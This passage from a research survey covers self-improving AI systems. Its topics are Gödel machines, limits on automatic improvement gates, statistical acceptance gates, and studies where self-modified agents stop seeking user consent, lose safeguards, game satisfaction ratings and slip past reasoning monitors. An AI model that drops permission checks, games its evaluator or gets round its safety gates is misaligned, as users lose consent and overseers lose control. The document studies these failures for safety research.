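After five rounds the first two columns are almost the same, with the bounded system slightly ahead. Most experiments of this kind stop after about five rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-set tasks to models that read images, reports that average accuracy on visual maths rose from 50.7% at the start to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. The gains had not slowed, which is evidence against the idea that all such loops stall early. However, R-Zero's 4B model was also still improving in maths after three rounds, then declined in the fourth.

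The most useful measurement would be the ratio of each gain to the one before. If the ratio settles at 0.6, the total is approaching a limit. If it climbs towards 1, as in the middle column (0.5, 0.67, 0.75), the total may or may not have a limit, and more rounds are needed to find out. The ratio means little unless each round uses the same amount of computing, and small gains need to be confirmed with repeated runs. R-Zero's second and third rounds added 0.4 and 0.6 points, which could easily be noise.

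Researchers would also need to record true accuracy as well as agreement, because agreement can rise while accuracy falls. They could test whether a plateau comes from a lack of outside information by restarting a stalled system with new tasks or a new world and checking whether the gains return.

A percentage score on a test cannot exceed 100, so even a system that kept improving without limit would appear to level off unless the questions kept getting harder.

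## The Gödel machine and automatic gates: can each change be guaranteed?

R-Zero replaces its solver after every round of training, whether or not the new one is better. Two decades earlier, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, described the opposite extreme in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps.

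### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and could be any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites that are worth making. It starts from axioms, statements assumed to be true, which describe the computer, the machine's own starting code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. The utility function is a formula for what the machine should maximise, usually the expected reward over the rest of its life.

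The searcher generates rewrites and proofs together. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid inference or a direct reading of the machine's own memory, so it cannot write down an invalid one. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current program})$$

where $u$ is the expected utility. Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so a rewrite has to beat waiting for anything that the searcher might find later.

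Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. Rewrite A would earn 5 points an hour, or 500 in total, but delete the proof searcher. Suppose also that the axioms imply that the searcher, left alone, will find a program after 20 hours that earns 8 points an hour. Waiting would then earn $20 \times 1 + 80 \times 8 = 660$ points, so the machine cannot prove that A is worth making. A version of A that keeps the searcher running would earn $20 \times 5 + 80 \times 8 = 740$ points, and the machine would adopt it.

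Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, meaning they do not lead to a contradiction, every rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher the machine started with. A different searcher might have found something better sooner. If an axiom describes the environment wrongly, the machine can also prove that a rewrite helps when it does harm.

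### Why useful proofs are rare

The Gödel machine has to ignore any rewrite whose benefit cannot be proved. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these can include the statement that a rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber answers that people cannot do much about such a rewrite either. The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence against this, since its gains came from edits that nobody had proved useful.

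Even when a proof exists, finding it can take too long. The machine's first searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the computing time. In a language with $K$ instructions, a program of length $l$ gets a share of $K^{-l}$. With 10 instructions and a length of 20, the share is $10^{-20}$. If that program needs a thousand steps to write its proof, the search takes about $10^{23}$ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that this method has the best possible order of complexity, but that kind of result ignores constant factors, such as the $10^{20}$ in this example.

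The machine could reduce the constant by first proving that a faster searcher is worth having. Schmidhuber expects small changes of this kind to be the easiest to justify. To show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief installation time, the machine does not have to calculate its exact utility with and without the change.

Changes to learning agents are much harder to prove useful. A proof that a new prompt helps a coding agent would need axioms that predict how a language model responds to the prompt, and nobody can write those.

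### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, so later rewrites depend on proofs that do not exist yet. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, and encountered a difficulty caused by Löb's theorem.

Suppose an agent acts only when a proof system $T$ proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs $T$ to prove a general principle: if $T$ proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that $T$ cannot prove this in general. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true", then $T$ already proves $S$. A system that proved this conditional for every statement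 $S$ would therefore prove that 0 = 1, which would make its proofs worthless.

The agent therefore cannot approve a successor on these general grounds, even an exact copy of itself. It could approve one with a weaker proof system, but that successor would have the same problem with its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Schmidhuber points out that any proof the Gödel machine acts on also covers the later self-changes that the rewrite leads to, but Löb's theorem suggests that the machine will often be unable to find such a proof when the benefit depends on trusting later proofs.

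The main reply is that a realistic agent reasons with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to change how they make decisions.

In the simplest case, the agent chooses one plan that covers every situation it might meet. Demski and colleagues assume that outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. A plan without self-rewriting can then achieve anything that a plan with it can, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could decide everything in one computation, and an agent that did would never have to trust its later decisions.

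An agent that makes one decision at a time can make choices that together leave it worse off. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability $p$, pressing green is worth $10(1-p)$ and pressing red is worth $5p$. Red looks better whenever $p$ is above two-thirds, even though two greens would pay more. Such an agent would have good reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues assume that these cases don't arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try weaker assumptions, but present all their results as mathematical sketches. So the reply removes a logical barrier to trusting a successor, but does not yet provide a way to check a particular rewrite.

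### A candidate that defeats any gate

A gate based on tests doesn't need proofs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether any fully automatic gate could always be right.

Moser and colleagues define a gate as a program $V$ that reads the code of the current agent $p$ and a candidate $q$, and always stops after accepting or rejecting the candidate. The true score $J$ measures what people care about and may not be computable. A gate is **sound** if it accepts only real improvements, meaning candidates with $J(q) > J(p)$, and **complete** if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete.

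The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate $q$ works like this:

1. It gets a copy of its own code. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that this is possible.)
2. It runs the gate on $p$ and itself.
3. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and 1 if the gate rejects.

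| Gate's decision | Output of $q$ | True score of $q$ | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, no better than $p$ | It accepted a change that is not an improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1, better than $p$ | It rejected a real improvement |

The candidate is good if rejected and bad if accepted, so the gate is wrong either way. The same construction works for nearly any score, as long as the score depends only on how a program behaves and some programs score higher than others.

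Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs do. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that no program can reliably certify general intelligence. Moser and colleagues add an explicit candidate that exploits the gate. Ofria's self-copying programs did something similar without any logic, by behaving differently during the test.

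### Searching, randomising and hiding

Moser and colleagues show that the possibly easier task of finding just one improvement in a list, without judging every candidate correctly, is also impossible. This holds even when the searcher can read the code of the program that generates the list. Their generator proposes a candidate $q$ first and then the current agent $p$ over and over. The candidate runs the searcher on this very list. If the searcher picks $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$. Otherwise, $q$ outputs 1 and is the only improvement in the list, so the searcher has missed it.

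The first theorem also rules out a gate that tosses coins and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every candidate, even though the tosses can't be predicted. If such a gate existed, an ordinary program could run through every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the gate's chance of accepting. For example, if the gate uses three tosses and accepts in six of the eight sequences, that chance is 75%. By accepting whenever the chance is at least half, the program would be right about every candidate, and the first theorem shows that no such program exists.

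Hiding the gate's code is more useful in practice. It prevents a proposer from building the bad candidate directly, although the candidate still exists. The protection also wears off, because each acceptance or rejection helps the proposer learn to predict the gate.

### What bounded tests recover

All these proofs depend on candidates that can run without a time limit. In practice, tests have time limits and the list of proposals is finite. If there are 20 proposals, for example, and each gets at most 60 seconds to be generated and 60 seconds to be tested, a program can try them all. It will find a proposal that beats the current agent on the timed test if any such proposal is generated in time, and it will never return one that fails to beat the agent on that test.

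The self-referring candidate no longer works. It would have to run the whole search within its own 60 seconds, but the search can take longer than that, so the candidate times out and scores 0.

This guarantee covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues show how far the timed score can drift from the true score over a chain of updates, even without trickery. The table shows such a chain for six tasks. A slow solution is correct but exceeds the time limit.

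| Agent | Fast correct solutions | Slow correct solutions | Failures | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another slow one. The gate's test registers the gain but not the loss, because it had already counted the broken solution as a failure for being slow. With $2k$ tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$.

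The chain shows only that such drift is possible, but real tests can also fail to detect the loss of a correct method. The coding agent SICA, for example, had only five minutes per task, so dropping a correct method that took longer would not have lowered its benchmark score.

A longer time limit reveals the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running quick tests in each round and a slower one occasionally. They do not know how quickly drift could build up if the proposer adapted to the schedule of slow tests.

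### Giving up completeness

The theorem rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. A gate can be trivially sound by rejecting every change, or trivially complete by accepting every change. A sound gate is useful when it still accepts many improvements.

The Gödel machine has a gate of this kind. Moser and colleagues show that under their simple score, any gate that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every improvement the system can prove by trying one proof after another. No program can list all the real improvements, because confirming that the current agent scores 0 may require confirming that it never stops. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could complete the list of provable improvements by adding the missing ones.

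An agent can miss infinitely many improvements and still find others, as long as higher scores are possible, so the theorem does not limit how far an agent can improve itself. It also does not apply to gates that consult a person, because a person is not a program that must always answer in a fixed way.

### Many tests, many chances for error

Tests of learning agents are also noisy, so a useless change sometimes passes by luck. Suppose a gate accepts a useless change 5% of the time. If the agent proposes 100 useless changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

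$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

or 99.4%, and on average five get through. The number of proposals is realistic, since AIDE² tried 99.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of error over the whole run. The method, SGM, starts with an error budget $\delta$, such as 5%, and each test uses up part of it. If there will be exactly 100 tests, each can have a 0.05% chance of accepting a useless change, because the chance of any error is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 5%.

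If nobody knows how many tests there will be, test number $k$ can get

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

In the sum of these shares, each subtracted term cancels the next added one. The total after 100 tests is $\delta(1 - 1/101)$, and it stays below $\delta$ however long the run lasts. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change really improves the chosen score.

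The guarantee holds only if the program chooses the candidate and the size of the test before it sees the results, and draws fresh test cases each time. Rejected candidates also use up the budget, and restarting the run must not refill it.

In one of the tests that Wu and colleagues use, the evidence for a candidate starts at 1. Each time the candidate beats the current agent on a task, the program multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and each time it loses, by 0.8. The gate accepts the candidate when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha_k$. A useless change wins half the time, so its average multiplier is 1 and its evidence doesn't tend to grow. The chance that its evidence ever reaches 40, for example, is at most 1 in 40.

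### The price in rejected improvements

As the budget runs down, the gate requires more evidence. On the first test, 21 wins in a row are enough for acceptance, but the tenth test requires 43. The next table shows how this affects a modest improvement that wins 55% of the time, when each test can use up to 512 comparisons. Wu and colleagues also calculated the chance of acceptance under the best possible test with the same error limit.

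| Test number | Allowed error | Evidence needed | Chance of acceptance | With the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 32,800 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the tenth attempt even the best one would reject about 85% of improvements of this size. To accept more of them, the gate would need more comparisons or a larger error budget.

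In this setting, if the run never ends, the gate eventually stops accepting changes, even if good proposals keep coming. A real improvement is at most $2^N$ times as likely to pass a test as a useless change, where $N$ is the largest number of comparisons per test. The expected total number of acceptances is therefore at most $2^N\delta$, which is finite. With 512 comparisons, this bound is far too large to predict when acceptances will stop. Larger tests later in the run could avoid this limit, and so might a sound way of sharing evidence between tests.

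### SGM in practice

Wu and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a program chose how finely to divide an interval when calculating 36 integrals, and its score was the share it got right. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When changes only had to pass a quick check on eight comparisons, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change. SGM accepted none and raised the final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations.

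However, a gate that simply allowed a 5% error on every test also made no mistakes. It ended with a very slightly higher score than SGM and needed fewer evaluations. The experiment therefore supports careful testing, but not the error budget in particular.

In the second setting, which used simulated changes with known effects, the budget did reduce errors. The share of runs with at least one false acceptance fell from 3.4–4.0% to 0.2% or less. The rate was low even without a budget, partly because a quick screen had removed most of the useless changes. Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were harmless, because the changes had no effect. The budget also reduced the number of real improvements accepted, especially when the improvements were small. When the best changes were large, SGM accepted 5.0 real improvements per run, compared with 5.4 for the gate without a budget. When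 they were small, it accepted 0.3 compared with 1.3, and about three-quarters of the progress was lost.

In the third, SGM supervised the training of an image classifier. Each round trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates, and the gate tested the most promising copy on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first candidate correctly classified 3,941 images that its parent got wrong and misclassified 954 that its parent got right, so the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the test these counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the accepted model scored 77.35%, up from 65.36%, and the rejected one scored 77.39%. Both decisions look sensible, but two are too few to estimate how often the gate makes the wrong decision.

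The original 2025 version of the paper claimed certified gains on the image task CIFAR-10 and the simple landing game LunarLander. Wu and colleagues withdrew both claims in the 2026 revision because the plotted lower limits for the gains were below zero.

### Limiting the share of errors

SGM treats a run with one bad update among 20 as a failure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST that instead limits the false evolution rate, the average share of accepted updates that are bad. An update counts as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen margin.

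This allows the gate to become less strict as it succeeds. In a run of 30 rounds with a limit of 30%, and leaving aside some caps, TRUST by default allows an error chance in each round of

$$0.01 \times (\text{updates accepted so far} + 1)$$

The gate allows 1% on the first test and 5% after four acceptances. Under SGM's schedule, the allowance shrinks with every test, whatever the outcome. TRUST also uses a language model to assess each proposal and allocate more of the budget to promising ones. The guarantee holds even if its assessments are wrong, because they affect only how the budget is divided.

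Gao and colleagues tested five gates on an agent that edits its own harness. They used two language models and three benchmarks: HotpotQA and DROP, which test reading, and APPS, which tests programming. The greedy gate accepts any update that scores higher on the validation tasks, much like RSEA's gate. PACE limits the chance of error within each round but not over the whole run. They tested two versions of SGM, which use different statistical tests. The table averages the results over the six combinations of model and benchmark, with five runs of each.

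| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted | Largest drop during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.0 |

One version of SGM accepted nothing and the other accepted only three updates across all its runs, because such tests need a lot of data. Gao and colleagues had 200 validation tasks for each benchmark. The simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe accepts a candidate only if its average lead over $n$ tasks is more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)/n}$, where $\alpha_k$ is the share of the error budget given to the $k$-th test. With 200 tasks and a 5% error budget, the required lead is 19 points on the first test and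 28 points on the tenth, which few single edits achieve.

TRUST made far fewer errors than the greedy gate, but its final score was only 1.2 points higher on average, and the greedy gate scored higher in two of the six combinations. Nearly half of the updates the greedy gate accepted were not improvements, yet it finished almost as high, probably because it also accepted far more real improvements. The main benefit of the stricter gate was stability, since the agent almost never got worse along the way.

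The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set the margin at 10 points and the limit at 30%, so they proved only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates would lower the score by 10 points or more. The proof also assumes that TRUST corrects enough for reusing the same validation tasks, and they have no method for calculating the necessary correction from data. In one combination, 23.3% of accepted updates were not improvements when TRUST made no correction, compared with 0% when it made a strong one.

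### What the gate must leave alone

| Question | The Gödel machine | SGM and TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher | A model, its training procedure or an agent's harness |
| What recombines | In one version, earlier proof-writing programs, which new ones can copy or call | Nothing that the gate requires: it compares one candidate with the current agent |
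| Who sets the tasks | The designers, through the utility function, and the environment | The researchers |
| Who judges | The machine's own proof rules | A statistical test on validation tasks |
| What stays fixed | The hardware's basic operation | The evaluator, the test and the record of the error budget |

The Gödel machine can change even its axioms and its utility function, if it can show from the current ones that the change is worthwhile. In SGM, by contrast, Wu and colleagues require that no candidate can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. A change to any of these needs a separate justification, because a test under the old score gives no evidence that a new score is good.

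A statistical gate also doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. In the chain of updates by Moser and colleagues, each new agent really does better on the timed tasks. With enough data, SGM would accept all three updates in the six-task example without making a statistical error, even though the true score fell from 6 to 3. An agent can become less safe in the same way if its tests measure only skill.

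## Safety after self-modification: what is lost when only skill is scored

Suppose a coding agent solves 62 tasks out of 100 and asks its user before changing a restricted file. A new version solves 64 because it no longer asks and spends the saved steps on the tasks. A gate that compares only the scores accepts the new version, and its descendants start from code that doesn't ask. If one of them started asking again and fell back to 62, the gate would reject it. As in the chain of updates by Moser and colleagues, a statistical gate would not help, because the new version is better at what the gate measures.

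### Programs that stop checking for permission

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of loss in small programs that perform protected actions. (Yunbei Zhang, the first author, is not the Jenny Zhang behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) The programs had to check a session's permissions, keep file changes inside an allowed folder, get approval for a tool, or get consent from a simulated user. Permissions changed between requests. In the consent tasks, asking carried a penalty of 12 units and acting a penalty of 1, so reusing an earlier yes avoided a large penalty. Programs could reuse consent as long as it still applied.

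A language model with fixed weights edited the programs. In each round it wrote two revisions, and the gate selected one of these or kept the current program. The model's instructions always required it to preserve the permission rules. The test environment kept its own record of protected actions, so a program could not hide one. Programs also had to complete the permitted work, so a program that refused everything failed.

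The main study had 288 matched sets of runs, each starting from a correct program called the founder. Zhang and colleagues varied the editor's goal, which program it edited, how many tests the gate used, and what happened when no program passed. Except where marked in the table, the gate used 12 tests for the first three rounds and all 24 after that. The table shows the results after 12 rounds.

| Condition | Unsafe, consent (of 72) | Unsafe, other tasks (of 216) | Fully correct (of 288) | Running cost saved |
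|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut costs, edit the current program | 48 | 17 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Cut costs, edit the founder | 7 | 3 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Make code clearer, edit the current program | 30 | 13 | 244 | 33.1% |
| All 24 tests from the start | 0 | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Roll back to a version that passes current checks | 0 | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |

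When the editor cut costs in the current consent program, 60 of the 61 switches from safe to unsafe behaviour also lowered the cost. By round 3, these programs had cut costs by 70.6%, but only 15.3% of them were safe. Many programs also became unsafe when the editor was asked only for clearer code, so pressure to save money was not the only cause.

Safe programs still cut running costs by more than 40% before testing costs. With testing included, the rollback method saves about 35% if each version handles 100 batches of work, but if each handles only one, testing costs more than the method saves.

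### Why detected failures kept running

A safe program can become unsafe when the rules change. Suppose a program stores an assistant's permission and rechecks it only when its version number changes. Later, the service makes the permission depend on a manager's access. Withdrawing the manager's access now cancels the assistant's permission without changing the version number, so the program keeps acting on the cancelled permission.

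Zhang and colleagues introduced changes like this in 48 runs. Half used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive, and half used OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. When selection relied on old test scores, 22 runs kept an unsafe program through 100 edits, even though each run's archive contained a correct one. In a matched comparison, updating the stored scores reduced the number of unsafe programs after 60 edits from 22 to 0. On separate tests with new combinations of events, the number fell from 25 to 3.

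A rejected program can keep running, because a common rule is to keep the current program when it and both revisions fail. Zhang and colleagues gave two editors the same 42 failed programs, and in 14 cases all three options failed. Returning to the founder restored safety in all 14 cases, while keeping the current program restored it in none.

Recovery also depended on which program was edited. When the three editor models from the main study spent six rounds editing the failed programs, 14 of the 42 remained unsafe, compared with one when they worked from the founder. Two stronger models left at most one unsafe program in either case.

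A version that passed old tests can be an unsafe fallback. In another set of 72 runs, after a rule change, the latest version that had passed the old tests was unsafe in 20 runs and made other errors in 15. The rollback method therefore reruns the tests and pauses if no version passes. In 24 runs where a new rule invalidated every stored program, a correct repair appeared within two rounds.

The problem did not appear in every setting. Zhang and colleagues also evolved the working notes of airline and retail assistants, then tested what the assistants did after a customer withdrew permission. The assistants proposed an unauthorised change in 63 of 672 tests before evolution and 57 afterwards.

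| Question | The permission-checking programs |
|---|---|
| What changes | The program that performs the protected actions |
| What recombines | Nothing in the main study: each revision has one parent |
| Who sets the tasks | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who judges | Tests that use the environment's own record of actions |
| What stays fixed | The editor model, the permission rules in the main study, and the test environment |

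### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, define misevolution as self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. Higher percentages in the table indicate greater safety.

| Route | What Shao and colleagues measured | Before | After | With a mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, Absolute Zero 7B | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
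| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code, SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt code with hidden malicious parts, Qwen3-235B | no earlier version | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code, AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

For the model route, all four tested versions of Absolute Zero, which trains on Python tasks that it sets itself, became less safe. A short round of safety training, tested on one version, restored most of the safety it had lost. SEAgent, which trains itself to use a computer, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of tests after training, up from 39.5%.

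SE-Agent stores strategies from past coding problems without changing its model's weights. Three rounds of this raised its success rate on 50 problems from 46% to 60%, but its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points. Telling the model to treat memories as references and decide independently restored some of the refusals without reducing its coding success.

The tool results do not measure change over time. In one test, agents built a tool for a harmless task, then faced a similar one where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe, but Shao and colleagues report no comparison without the earlier tool. They suggest scanning new tools and checking them again before reuse, but did not test these steps. In the other test, shown in the table, agents had to package outside code as a tool, and an explicit safety instruction helped a lot.

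AFlow searches for better workflows, or sequences of steps. After 20 rounds, its accuracy on a set of programming problems had risen from 81.6% to 93.3%. The winning workflow wrote three answers and chose one. Given a malicious request, the choosing step could select a complete harmful program over a mere imitation of one. Adding a safety instruction to that step helped only a little.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving assistant with one that could not change itself, to separate the effect of evolution from chance. The evolved assistants completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others, but failed 316 of 720 safety tests while the others failed none. The safety results exaggerate the risk, because the study searched for tests that only the evolved assistant would fail. Across all the candidate tests, the evolved assistants failed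 32% and the others failed 24%.

### Omission, dilution or gaming

These losses have at least three possible explanations. The score may omit safety, so removing a safeguard leaves it unchanged or even raises it. New experience may dilute earlier safety training. Or the agent may game the evaluator, so the harmful act itself raises the score.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) provides the clearest test of omission. The agents had a harness with four written safeguards. In most runs, each round proposed deleting one safeguard at random, and a gate accepted or rejected the deletion based on task success. One safeguard told the agent to ask an owner before deleting data. Liu and Long controlled how much this safeguard lowered task success by having the owner sometimes not reply, which made the task fail.

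| Task success lost to the safeguard | Runs that lost protection, statistical gate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.03 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.08 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.15 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.32 | 4 of 6 |

Under a greedy gate, the agent lost protection no matter how much its safeguards lowered the skill score, because some random deletions passed by luck. Leaving safety out of the score can therefore do damage even when a safeguard doesn't reduce skill. Dilution of the model's training cannot explain the loss, since its weights never changed, and random deletions are not attempts to game the score.

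Dilution fits the Absolute Zero results better. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the coding tasks that one model had set itself, yet its rate of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. When they instead trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, the rate fell to 52.3%. Imitation has no reward to game, so the loss can occur without gaming. (SIMA 2's training similarly made it worse at mathematics and science.) But the correct solutions were also chosen without regard to safety. Adding safety examples to the same training would test dilution better, but Shao and colleagues did not try this.

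Gaming is clearest in their customer-service example. They gave seven models records of past actions and satisfaction ratings, in which refunds, for instance, had been rated highly. An average of 71.8% of responses then went against the interests of the user or the company, for example by giving a refund to someone who had only asked about the exchange policy, compared with none when the models had no records. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows that models can learn such shortcuts, but not how often they will.

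In a 100-round simulation, safety was stable at first but collapsed after the agent got a high rating for an unreasonable refund. Absolute Zero's safety declined gradually, which suggests a different cause. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), which also studies rewarded rule-breaking, reports that repeated high rewards quickly eroded models' safety training and that current reinforcement-learning alignment methods gave limited protection.

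### Making safety a condition of acceptance

The simplest safeguard is to accept a new version only if it scores higher and still passes the safety tests. The version that solves 64 tasks would then be rejected for not asking. In the main study by Zhang and colleagues, using all 24 tests from the start prevented every unsafe result. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes repeating such checks at every release.

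An agent can pass these tests even after losing some of its protection. Suppose two safeguards each prevent an agent from using another person's password. If one is deleted, the other still works, so the new version passes a safety test but has no backup. In one study, So and colleagues compared four gates on an agent with overlapping safeguards like these, then ran the resulting harnesses with a weaker model.

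| Gate | Runs that lost protection | Password misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| Greedy, plus a safety test of each new version | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Greedy, plus safety tests with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Statistical gate on task success | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The statistical gate did best because these safeguards barely reduced task success, so deleting them brought no clear gain. When safeguards reduced task success more, additional data made this gate less safe. When the owner's silence lowered task success by 0.15, all six runs kept their protection with 20 tasks per test but lost it with 40, because the larger test was better at detecting the real gain from deleting the safeguard.

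Removing each safeguard in turn still worked when safeguards interfered with the task, but keeping them lowered the agent's task success by 0.35. Changing models also reduced safety much less with stronger models than with weaker ones.

### Protected parts, rollback and isolation

Another option is to put the safeguards where the agent cannot edit them. In four runs, So and colleagues did this while letting a model rewrite the rest of the harness. There was no misuse with the original model and about 2% with the weaker one. When they protected only the instruction to ask the owner, six runs stayed safe even though the agent lost other safeguards, but task success was 0.05 lower.

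Protecting the text of the safety rules does not fully protect safe behaviour. One agent added advice outside the protected text against extra account checks. In a separate test, the prompt optimiser GEPA left the safety rules untouched but added an instruction to use stored passwords. With the weaker model, two of GEPA's three final harnesses misused passwords, one in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40.

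The gate needs protection too. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a gate the agent can loosen or delete is just another thing for it to optimise. Lenat had to protect part of EURISKO for a similar reason.

Changes to an agent's code, prompts and notes are the easiest to undo. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes these changes as reversible, but says that any update to a model's weights invalidates earlier safety results and calls for new tests. It recommends treating a self-improving agent as untrusted code and running it in a protected environment. Shao and colleagues also recommend isolated execution, along with a permanent log of changes and a tested way to roll them back, but they did not measure how well these safeguards work.

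Isolation can limit the damage an agent does without correcting its faults. When Zhang and colleagues blocked unauthorised actions as they happened, no program caused harm, but 35 of the 288 final programs still failed to do their permitted work correctly.

Stored skills can also carry harm from one session to the next. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious and harmless tasks, then cleared everything except the skill library. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the harm reappeared during harmless tasks in a new session. Checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

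Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools, because a faulty tool can cause harm even when the reasoning looks normal.

### Longer runs

The loops that So and colleagues ran lasted only eight rounds, but their calculations suggest that the statistical gate would leave 19% of runs unprotected by round 64, even with low-cost safeguards.

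The longest runs by Zhang and colleagues lasted 100 edits. Even when the system rechecked programs against the current rules, 8 of 48 runs at some point selected a program that was unsafe on the separate tests. One run was safe at edit 20, unsafe at 63, safe at 68 and unsafe again at 93, each time with different code. The editor never changed in these experiments, so they do not show whether the same protections would work for hyperagents, which also rewrite the procedure that edits them.
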